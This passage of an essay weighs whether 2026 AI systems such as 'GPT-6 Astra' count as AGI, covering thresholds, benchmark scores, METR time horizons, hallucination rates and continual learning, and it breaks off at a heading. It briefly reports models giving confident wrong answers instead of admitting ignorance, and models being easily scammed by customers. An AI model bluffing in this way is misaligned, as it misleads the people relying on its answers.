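Even the most lenient of these standards excludes a quarter of people. The correlation of 0.5 is a convenient round figure, and real abilities won't all be equally correlated, but the general result doesn't depend on that assumption. A standard set at the median would exclude half of all people even if the ten abilities were perfectly correlated.

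A rule that allows some failures is much easier to meet. If a person must beat the median on only eight of the ten abilities, about 5% of people pass when the abilities are independent and 27% when they correlate at 0.5. The share of people who qualify therefore depends heavily on how many failures are allowed by "most" in Morris and colleagues' definition and "almost all" in Chen and colleagues'.

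### Abilities that some people lack

Lowering the pass marks doesn't help a person who lacks the tested ability entirely. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that some definitions of AGI have since included his test. A person paralysed from the neck down can't do this, and also can't grease a car or have a fight, as the machine Minsky predicted in 1970 was supposed to do.

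Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels, which removes this problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise them for giving no reason, arguing that physical tasks are at least as easy to test as mental ones. They consider ranking the mental above the physical a value judgment, which anyone writing a definition should acknowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues do give a reason for excluding movement and touch. They want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

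Yet eyes and ears are sensors too, and Hendrycks and colleagues give vision and hearing ten points each. They could reply that they are testing what the mind does with images and sounds, such as mentally rotating a shape. A blind person can do something similar by touch, but couldn't answer the questions in the form used in the test. A blind person would therefore lose most of the points for vision and some for working memory, where several tasks involve remembering images or following a long video. A person unable to form new long-term memories would lose most or all of the ten points for storing them.

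Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and later earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote several books. Any sensible definition of general intelligence would include her, but she could hardly have scored above 80 on this test.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their test for machines, not to classify disabled people. But they adapted it from tests for humans, and disability advocates have long objected to some of those tests. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain, advocates object that standardised tests ignore how well a disabled person can do in a broader social setting. Eugenicists also used intelligence tests, so it is reasonable to ask who would fail such a test before adopting it as the measure of general intelligence.

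People also cite disabilities to defend current models. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with neurological deficits. The models can't recall earlier conversations, and their memories are vague, as in Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder in which people often fill gaps in their memory with false memories. Duffy doesn't think such a deficit disqualifies a patient from being generally intelligent, and his comparison suggests that it shouldn't disqualify a model either.

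### A standard for machines is not a verdict on people

People who define AGI are usually setting a standard for machines, which weakens the complaint about high thresholds. An aviation authority doesn't insult pilots by requiring an automatic landing system to work in fog too thick for any of them to land by eye. Similarly, a government that wants to know when machines could replace its scientists needs a standard at the level of good scientists, even though most of its citizens would fail it.

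Mark Gubrud's original 1997 definition of AGI, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), had a practical purpose of this kind. He meant systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. No soldier could fill every post in an army, but Gubrud was interested in what an army could do with the machines. The owner of a capable model can also run thousands of copies at once, so for some purposes it makes more sense to compare the model with a workforce than with one employee.

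None of this justifies calling such a standard "human-level". Different thresholds can have different names. One definition in the same collection uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Hendrycks and colleagues keep "AGI" for human-level cognition and use "Replacement AI" for a machine that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2025 essay would call a machine that matched the best humans at everything a weak form of superintelligence. Whichever names are adopted, separate ones let readers tell which threshold a forecast or contract refers to, whether or not anyone raised the threshold on purpose.

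The complaint is much stronger against someone who concludes that a machine lacks general intelligence because it failed one of these tests. If people are generally intelligent and most of them fail the test, failing it can't prove that anything lacks general intelligence. Someone who wants to keep the test has to give up either the claim that it measures general intelligence or the claim that ordinary people have it, and hardly anyone would give up the second.

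A machine's failure might still be stronger evidence than a person's. Someone who doesn't know the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule has probably never studied much chemistry. Lack of study can't explain the same failure in a language model trained on thousands of chemistry books, so the failure may reveal more about the model. The same reasoning that makes a widely trained machine's exam results less impressive also makes some of its failures more worrying.

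People can also learn. An adult who knows nothing about call centres could probably become a decent operator in a few weeks, and it would be unreasonable to judge either a person or a machine before any training. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a test that allows for this. The machine works through a computer, as a remote employee would, and might first train as a call-centre operator and then take calls with continuing feedback. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. A reader of the 2025 essay suggested a related standard, the median person after a month's training. The reader pointed out that without the training, AGI wouldn't need to know the rules of chess, since most people don't know them.

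Allowing time to learn makes a demanding definition fairer to ordinary people, because it counts what they could learn to do as well as what they already know. But people would still fall short of "anything a human can do", because few could match Einstein after a month of lessons and no one lives long enough to learn every trade.

### One gap or many

Duffy's comparison with neurological patients also has a limit, because a patient with amnesia may lack only one of the ten abilities. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got less than half marks on five of them on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale: none for storing long-term memories, three out of ten for speed, and four each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and scored 57 overall. Later models may have filled some of these gaps. But excusing one gap by pointing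 to an amnesiac, and another by pointing to a blind person, doesn't show that a system with all these gaps at once is still general.

Majumdar's mathematics suggests one way to allow for gaps without naming any ability as essential. Besides a system's average performance, he defines a measure that ignores a small share of failures:

G = the highest θ such that P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is a level of performance, P is the probability over tasks drawn at random, and δ is the share of tasks on which the system may fall short of θ. If the tasks are spread evenly over ten abilities and δ is 0.1, a system can fail completely at any one of them and still get a high score. A person with amnesia would therefore do well on this measure, though GPT-5 would not.

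Helen Keller's case shows why counting gaps in ability isn't enough to judge general intelligence. Many of the speed and working-memory questions in *A Definition of AGI* also depend on sight or hearing, so she might have scored below half marks on three or four of the ten abilities, compared with five for GPT-5. She could still study, write, travel and argue about politics, because she used touch where other people use sight and hearing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and deny that it is a single unified capacity. She qualifies under their definition because it counts the goals she could achieve, regardless of how she achieved them.

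A fair test would give machines the same allowance. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions" and think can create a "brittle illusion" of general ability. For example, a model that can't store new memories can keep a long record of its work in its prompt or search a database. But a person with amnesia who manages daily life with a notebook really can manage, and it would be inconsistent to credit the notebook and dismiss the database on principle. Their better objection is that a long prompt takes a lot of computation, strains the model's attention and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, the workaround fails because it doesn't do the job, and a person whose notebook failed in the same way would have the same problem.

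## The case that current systems are not yet general

One argument that AGI hasn't arrived sets a high threshold, such as Einstein's abilities, which a machine with an ordinary person's skills wouldn't meet. Another is that current models fail at things nearly everyone can do, so they don't meet even a low threshold. Critics of the September announcements often use both arguments, which need different evidence. A model's failure at an ordinary task, such as booking a plumber, supports the second argument, but no test result can show that the threshold should be high.

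### Why set the threshold high?

When Shane Legg proposed comparing machines with typical people, Marcus replied that nobody judges a calculator that way. Humans are bad at multiplying long numbers, but a calculator should be right every time. He expects the same reliability from a car's accelerator and from a chatbot writing a biography. In his view, an AGI should recognize which requests it can carry out, do those, and decline the rest. He compared Legg's standard to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. His preferred definition, which he repeats in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, requires flexibility and generality, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

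The calculator is a persuasive example partly because perfect calculators cost almost nothing. Firms can't hire a perfect lawyer, so they pay ones who sometimes make mistakes, and they might well pay for a machine only as good as the average lawyer. The fair human comparison for arithmetic is also a person using a calculator, who is nearly always right. But neither point addresses Marcus's demand that a machine should identify what it can't do. A bookkeeper who is unsure of a tax rule asks somebody, so a machine that invents the rule is worse in that respect, even if it can correctly state far more tax rules.

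Todd finds it uninteresting that a model with an olympiad medal beats nearly any randomly chosen adult at mathematics, because employers don't hire people at random. A hospital that needs a radiologist will compare the machine with radiologists. This is a good reason to use skilled people as the standard for each job, but a weaker reason to require one system to meet that standard in most jobs, since no hospital expects its radiologist to draft contracts as well.

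Todd has another reason for wanting breadth. An AI that can do only some of what people can is a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that could do almost everything would be more like an addition to the labour force. It could also do scientific research and develop better AI. Economic growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet, but Todd thinks true AGI could speed it up enormously, or leave people with little power over events.

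Some people add that "AGI" always meant a system able to transform the economy or endanger the public. This is only partly true historically. Gubrud had armies and weapons factories in mind in 1997, but Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for consequences. Anthropic's phrase "powerful AI" leaves out the word "general". According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the phrase means a system that is more skilled than the most capable humans and can work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. Todd himself accepts that an AI could transform the world through scientific research and still be unable to do most other jobs. A system might therefore meet a threshold based on consequences without being general.

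### The ten-task bet

In December 2024 Marcus turned his high standard into a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They agree that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

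They expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks and experts to manage two more. The remaining four are at the limit of what the most gifted people can do.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
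| The most gifted people | Write a Pulitzer-standard book; write an Oscar-standard screenplay; make a Nobel-standard discovery; translate mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The everyday and expert tasks add up to six, so a system needs at least two from the bottom row to reach eight. If a machine matched a competent professional at everything but had no exceptional ability, Brundage would lose the bet. An amendment has made even one of the everyday tasks harder by requiring obituaries of the length and quality found in the *New York Times*. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The objection is fair if somebody uses a low score to argue that a model lacks ordinary human breadth, but it is weaker against Marcus, who has said he wants a high standard.

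On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it a genuine advance but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Translating proofs seems the closest to being achieved. Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, links to Anthropic's account of a 13-million-line computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by its model Claude. But the bet is about proofs in general, and one clarification suggests testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to get all 20 right.

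### What the tests of Astra cover

A critic who would accept a low threshold has to show that current models fall below it. AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed, and began by noting that none of them is generally accepted. These are some of the scores OpenAI reported.

| Test | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
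| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | System administration and software engineering | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

Marcus had guessed that Astra, like other recent models, would do best where someone can verify the answer, and the order of these scores roughly fits his guess. But percentages on different tests aren't comparable, and without human scores on the same workflows, 41.4% doesn't show that Astra is worse at them than an office worker.

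AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing Test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. These gaps weaken the claim that AGI has been shown to exist, but they are much weaker evidence against Astra itself, which may have abilities that nobody has tested.

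Marcus points out that outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't tell how much a high exam score reflects material the model has already seen. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that when a test is known in advance, developers end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. He proposes a work test in which a judge can set any computer-based job without revealing it beforehand. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that the term AGI never meant success on fixed tests. The failures on Todd's list are useful here because they come from ordinary life rather than from published tests.

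### How long a task can a model finish?

Todd wrote in early 2026 that nearly everyone could still outdo the models at jobs lasting more than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. The best-known measurements of how long a task models can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and to skilled people, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself runs.

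The horizon for 80% success is much shorter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. The curve behind these figures has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. For *p* to be 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*b* must be one quarter. Since 15 is about a quarter of 59, *b* must be close to 1 for this model. Setting *b* to exactly 1, so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, gives the following horizons.

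| Success rate | Odds | If the 50% horizon is 1 hour | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 hour | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 7 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 36 seconds | 10 minutes |

The bottom row extrapolates the curve a long way, so it is only a rough guide. Much of the gap between 50% and 80% is expected, though. If a worker has the same small chance in every minute of making a mistake that ruins the task, and completes hour-long tasks half the time, they will complete tasks of about 19 minutes 80% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes is somewhat worse, probably because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and the model fails at some short ones too.

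Horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026, METR's table listed 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR doesn't appear to have published a figure for Astra. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the models can now complete self-contained software tasks at the edge of Todd's limit at least half the time.

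A model with a 50% success rate might always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the other half, in which case a manager can learn which is which. Or it might have a 50% chance on every task. Then, if somebody can check the results, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance that at least one is right. A customer can't get independent attempts by hiring the same contractor three times, because the contractor will notice the repetition.

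Decorating a bathroom is also a different kind of long task. It may need only five hours of a person's attention, spread over six weeks in which other people change their minds. METR's horizon measures the five hours. Ng's proposed test comes closer to measuring the whole project because it runs for several days. Astra's low AutomationBench score gives some support to Todd's claim. So does Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, which reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor at reasoning across large documents, a skill long projects require.

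The evidence on the other side includes an October METR assessment, described in Shapira's notes, which found research at Anthropic progressing at about twice its earlier rate, largely because of AI. This shows that AI is useful in projects lasting months, but not that it can run them. A critic can still say that no published evidence shows a model managing an ordinary project for weeks, which most adults can do.

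### Learning after training

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, doesn't think AGI has arrived either. At an AI summit in New Delhi, he said current systems lacked continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. According to Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*, a company finishes training a model before releasing it, and the model can't update its knowledge afterwards. Legg also named learning over long periods when he explained why current models fell short of his minimal AGI.

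In-context learning makes up for part of this. If a user explains how she wants her invoices laid out, the model will probably get the next one right, but its weights stay the same. In heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis calls this a "goldfish brain": the model can look something up on the internet, but what it finds doesn't change the model and is gone when the session ends. Todd estimated that models could learn from experience only within about a week's worth of context.

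An obvious remedy is to save notes and feed them back to the system next time. This works for invoices, because a sentence can contain everything the system needs to know. It works less well for skills that people pick up by practice and can't fully describe, like telling from a customer's voice that she is about to cancel. Most people are noticeably better at the job after six months in a call centre, but they could write down very little of what they learned.

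Storing everything is a poor way to give a model memory, because the model then has to search an ever longer record. Hassabis told Big Technology that models need more efficient ways to keep what matters and drop the rest, as the brain does. He thought AGI was "maybe" one or two big breakthroughs away, with continual learning and better memory among them. He left open whether larger versions of existing methods might be enough.

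This is the critics' best example, because the limitation follows from how companies build and release models, and no benchmark score removes it. It doesn't settle the question by itself, since people with amnesia can still be generally intelligent. But they are rare exceptions, and the critics claim that the models lack something nearly everyone has.

### Reliability and knowing when to stop

Hassabis complains that models are inconsistent, because the same model can do something very hard and then get something easy wrong. Marcus thinks robustness is the key question about Astra. Test averages don't show whether a model is robust, because its average score can rise while it keeps making its strangest mistakes.

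Some of the best evidence concerns hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. Live Science reports that on OpenAI's internal tests the rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 4.2% for Astra. That is a big improvement but may still be too little for some jobs. Marcus and Brundage's task allows no made-up cases. If a legal brief has 50 citations and each independently has a 4.2% chance of being false, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.958⁵⁰, or about 12%. At the older rate it would be about 0.15%.

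Artificial Analysis found much higher rates, 92% for the older model and 51% for Astra, because it counts only the questions a model doesn't get right and measures how often the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. If Astra failed to answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 51% would mean 153 wrong answers and 147 admissions. Recognizing when it doesn't know is close to the ability that Marcus asked for, and the improvement is real. Even so, people would soon stop trusting a colleague who bluffed about half the time when she didn't know something.

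Neither measurement comes with a human score, which a critic would need to prove that nearly everyone does better. People also misremember facts and overrate their own knowledge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, noticed that after the launch OpenAI cut its published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changed it back. They suspected the company of rerunning tests with small changes in search of the best result. Fried wrote on launch day that it remained to be seen whether Astra could handle advanced real-world work without critical errors, and a few weeks of use haven't produced a record that would answer this.

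### Screens, drones and swindlers

Todd also listed visual manipulation and navigation, writing that the models of early 2026 often failed at simple tasks on websites and couldn't pilot a drone. Part of this is going out of date. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, and that the average time per task fell from 75 minutes to 40. Live Science reports that Astra also scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, which tests whether a model can reconstruct three-dimensional objects by writing design code, so it can evidently do some demanding spatial work.

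Flying a drone through a building, however, requires reacting within a fraction of a second. A model that needs 40 minutes for a computer task may understand every camera image and still react too slowly to avoid a wall. Special-purpose programs can react quickly enough, but they don't make Astra more general. Legg's complaint that models reason poorly about scenes and diagrams needs new tests, and a failure rate of more than a quarter on OSWorld suggests that models can't yet use a screen as easily as an office worker can.

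The last everyday failure is that models are easy to cheat. Todd's example is a model that manages a vending machine while customers try to scam it. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to how well a model resists scams, because their questions don't change in response to its answers the way a swindler's tactics do. If a model resists 99% of attempts and a thousand people try, about ten will succeed, and they can tell everyone else what worked. A trick that fools one shop assistant may not fool the next, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a trick that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the others.

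None of Astra's headline scores measures this, so Todd's claim rests on older models. It is also less clearly true than his other claims that "almost all humans" would do better, because many people lose money to fraud. But most of those people would probably still refuse to give away a crate of drinks, even if the customer had a convincing story.

### Which old failures have gone

Critics' lists of missing abilities go out of date quickly. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis listed reasoning first, followed by hierarchical planning and long-term memory. By the New Delhi summit, reasoning was no longer among the three main gaps he named.

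| Alleged failure | Who listed it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hassabis | Largely overtaken where someone can check the answer |
| Arithmetic with long numbers | Marcus, 2023 | Overtaken for models that can run a program |
| Learning the rules of a game | Marcus, 2023 | Overtaken in closed environments such as ARC-AGI-3 |
| Summaries without inventions | Marcus, 2023 | Much better, still unreliable |
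| Driving in unusual conditions | Marcus, 2023 | Progress by special-purpose driving systems, which are narrow |
| Doing as well as children at *Pokémon* | Todd, 2026 | Doubtful since Astra, which is good at unfamiliar games |
| Novel research | Todd, 2026 | Overtaken in parts of mathematics |
| Long-term planning | Hassabis | Better, still open |
| Continual learning | Hassabis | Still open |

The entry on research changed most suddenly. Todd had written that models were weaker than human experts at novel research. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, which took an average of three hours of heavy computation each. The model that produced them hasn't been released, so the solutions don't show what Astra can do, and mathematics is unusual in that a computer can often check the result. But the claim that AI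 can't do original research now needs qualification.

Most of the failures that AI systems have overcome involved problems with definite answers, which developers can turn into millions of practice examples. The remaining failures mostly involve long tasks that require good judgement and that no one grades. Recent progress is a reason to expect that systems will soon overcome these too, and so to expect AGI, but current systems still fail at them.

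### Missing software or missing ability?

One reply to the critics is that the intelligence is already there and engineers only have to build the right software around it. The best evidence for this reply involves memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at a low setting for reasoning effort, the same model scored 17.5% on the benchmark when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.0% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. Someone who saw only the lower score might have wrongly concluded that Astra couldn't work out an unfamiliar environment.

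Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in the models' own skills. He adds that building the right software is a large part of the challenge, so if nobody has built it, AGI doesn't exist yet. He is right about the timing, just as unassembled parts aren't a bicycle even if assembly would take ten minutes. But this second point no longer applies once the software exists, and critics should then test the model together with the best software available.

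Who assembles the system also matters. If one memory program helps a model with nearly every task, it is reasonable to count the program as part of the system, but if engineers have to write new software for each job, some of the generality comes from them. Marcus and Brundage's bet allows about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. That seems reasonable, since people also need training before they can do most jobs, and ten weeks is short for an apprenticeship.

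### People are uneven too

The other common reply is that everybody has strengths and weaknesses. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless with money and unable to follow a map, yet no one doubts that she has general intelligence. Greg Brockman made a similar argument about machines before Astra's release. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he told an interviewer AGI would still be "jagged", but that even its weakest abilities would be good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

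Hassabis doesn't think current systems are general. "A true general intelligence system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness," he said, as quoted in *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas*. He said that expert mathematicians don't make mistakes on easy problems. Good mathematicians do sometimes drop a minus sign, but he has noticed a real difference between people and models. People's abilities vary mostly between subjects, so an employer whose surgeon can't manage money can hire an accountant. A model's unevenness is harder to plan around, since it can solve a very difficult problem but fail an elementary one in the same subject because of how somebody phrased it.

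How much this matters depends on how badly the systems do at their weakest tasks, and Brockman and Hassabis could agree about that if they saw the results. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this was a prediction, and a single trivial failure wouldn't prove much, because most adults could also find something that some eight-year-old does better.

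A count of failures doesn't measure the eight-year-old's ability to learn. If she can't do something today, someone can show her, and after a few weeks of practice she may be able to do it without thinking. Adults fill many of their gaps the same way, which is one reason people seem general even though each person knows how to do so little. A model can fill a gap during a task if instructions and notes are enough. Otherwise, its developer has to train it again.

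## The case that general intelligence is the wrong measure

People who say that current systems are not yet general usually take humans as their example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, denies that humans have it. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast in December 2025. Other critics accept that psychologists measure something they call general intelligence, but object to its use in ranking people. Both groups think AI researchers should stop making AGI their goal.

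### Are people general?

LeCun's main example was chess. "We suck," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, because people can't hold enough positions in memory to search through them. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose paper LeCun co-wrote, argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history, is good only compared with other people, and that writing a program that beats him isn't very hard. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving about, and those skills are often the hardest for machines. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

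The chess example shows a low level of skill, not a narrow range of skills. Someone who loses to a phone at chess can still learn chess, along with bridge, plumbing and Portuguese. Fast Company (2025) reports that many people in AI and neuroscience answer LeCun by saying that humans can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator. Goldfeder and colleagues give a better example, echolocation, which bats do superbly and most people can't do at all. But some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though much less precisely than a bat.

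Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate, which is the ideal behind Legg and Hutter's formula. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it meets, but said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, let alone science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

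The qualifier "given enough time" matters a great deal. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play exactly as well as the program. But if the program takes a billion steps to choose a move, a person doing one step a second would need nearly 32 years. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

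It is true that a brain can represent only a sliver of the possible rules. The porch light that depended on three yes/no facts could follow any of 256 rules, but with 60 such facts the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁰. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits could represent fewer than one in 2^(10¹⁸) of them. But any machine we could build would do about as badly, and nearly all the rules are patternless noise that nobody would want to learn. This standard is no use for comparing Carlsen, Astra and a pocket calculator, because all three are extremely narrow by it.

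Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault. If a system is general when it can learn anything in theory, and today's large models approximately can, then they are already general. Yet at Davos a month later he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). He evidently thinks AGI requires more than this theoretical capacity, including the continual learning and consistency he finds missing. His distinction refutes the claim that people aren't general in *any* meaningful sense, but it doesn't settle how much a machine would have to do in practice to count as AGI.

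Some psychologists share LeCun's doubts. Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, has said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. She emphasises trade-offs between abilities. For example, young children explore widely but are bad at carrying out a plan, and adults tend to be the reverse. Steven Pinker has complained that most descriptions of AGI are either circular or credit it with an almost magical power to solve any problem. Gopnik's trade-offs are good reason to doubt that one mind could be best at everything, but a mind can have broad abilities without being the best at all of them. Pinker's complaint applies more to vague descriptions of AGI than to a definition with a list of tests.

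### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of AI's goal should be achievable, consistent with its own wording, and possible to test. They find that the well-known definitions of AGI all fail at least one requirement. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, and they don't think such an adult is general. They consider OpenAI's definition untestable because a tester would have to keep adding new kinds of work.

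They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this resembles the definition of François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Unlike him, they refuse to call this ability general, and they don't want to measure progress against humans.

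Goldfeder and colleagues begin their argument for specialisation with limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each. Training on one task can also make a network worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins so well partly because its designers built it only for that task, and Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason why the same system should also fold laundry.

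The evidence for this is mixed. Gato did worse at Atari than a similar network trained only on Atari, but SEAgent's single model for several applications outperformed the specialist models that had taught it. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some broad models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and they credit the models' success to this specialisation. They may be right, but the user still has one system that handles many kinds of task. Specialised parts may be a good way to build a general system, as they seem to be in the brain, which the paper describes as "a system of systems".

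SAI is also more general than its name suggests. Its standard, "any task humans can do", is again the pooled one that no individual can meet. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by requiring only that the machine be able to *learn* each task, not that it have every skill at once. They describe something close to a general method, a learner that can become a specialist in almost anything.

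Measuring how fast a system learns is fairer than testing only what it already knows, but someone still has to choose which skills to time and how much each counts. Suppose one machine learns bookkeeping in two days and welding in 30, while another takes ten days to learn each. If the two skills count equally, the second machine is faster, averaging ten days against 16. If nine jobs in ten are like bookkeeping and the rest are like welding, the first machine is faster because its average falls to 4.8 days. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss checklists of skills because nobody could test every skill, but timing how fast a system learns every skill is also impossible. They restrict SAI to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define the term.

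### General over which tasks?

Majumdar turns this difficulty into a formal argument. In simplified form, he measures a system's generality as its average performance over a collection of tasks:

average = Σ w(τ) · s(τ)

Here τ is a task, w(τ) is the share of the time it comes up, and s(τ) is the system's score on it within a stated budget of time, memory, data and tools. The shares add up to 1. A machine might score 90 on written tasks and 20 on physical ones, while a person scores 60 on both.

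| Written share | Physical share | Machine's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 76 | 60 |
| 57% | 43% | 60 | 60 |
| 40% | 60% | 48 | 60 |

The machine and the person are the same in every row, but the machine goes from clearly ahead to clearly behind. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is undefined until somebody specifies the tasks, their frequencies and the budget. He applies this to people too. Human ability is adapted to a particular way of life, and people routinely fail at sums that are trivial for machines.

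He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. If a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, an average score on a scale from 0 to 100 can move by at most one point, so only a system within a point of the threshold could lose its status. But if the tester changes every task slightly, for instance by rewording it, a system that depends on the original wording might fail almost everywhere, although a person would hardly notice the difference. This is a serious worry about language models, because they handle different versions of the same problem unevenly.

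Majumdar argues that no computer program, including the system itself, could correctly decide for every possible system whether it is AGI. This is less troubling than it sounds, because the same kind of limit applies to nearly every interesting question about what programs do. Engineers can't write a checker that finds every fault in every program, but they can still gather good evidence about a particular one.

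Generality is always relative to some set of tasks, but the idea is still useful. Fitness is relative too, since how a swimmer and a weightlifter rank depends on the events. People can still call both fitter than someone who gets breathless on the stairs, because they do better over any reasonable choice of events. A language model is more general than Deep Blue in this sense. Comparing a language model with a person is much harder, because each does far better on some tasks and reasonable people can disagree about how much those tasks should count.

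Researchers who leave the tasks unstated may also be putting off decisions they need to make, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* calls "generality debt". The paper identifies eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the number of tasks, the variety of goals, the kinds of data a system accepts and its success on material absent from training. A company can advertise a model as general and leave a hospital to find out whether it summarises patients' notes well. Someone has to test that eventually, and testing usually costs less before the hospital depends on the model.

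### The g factor

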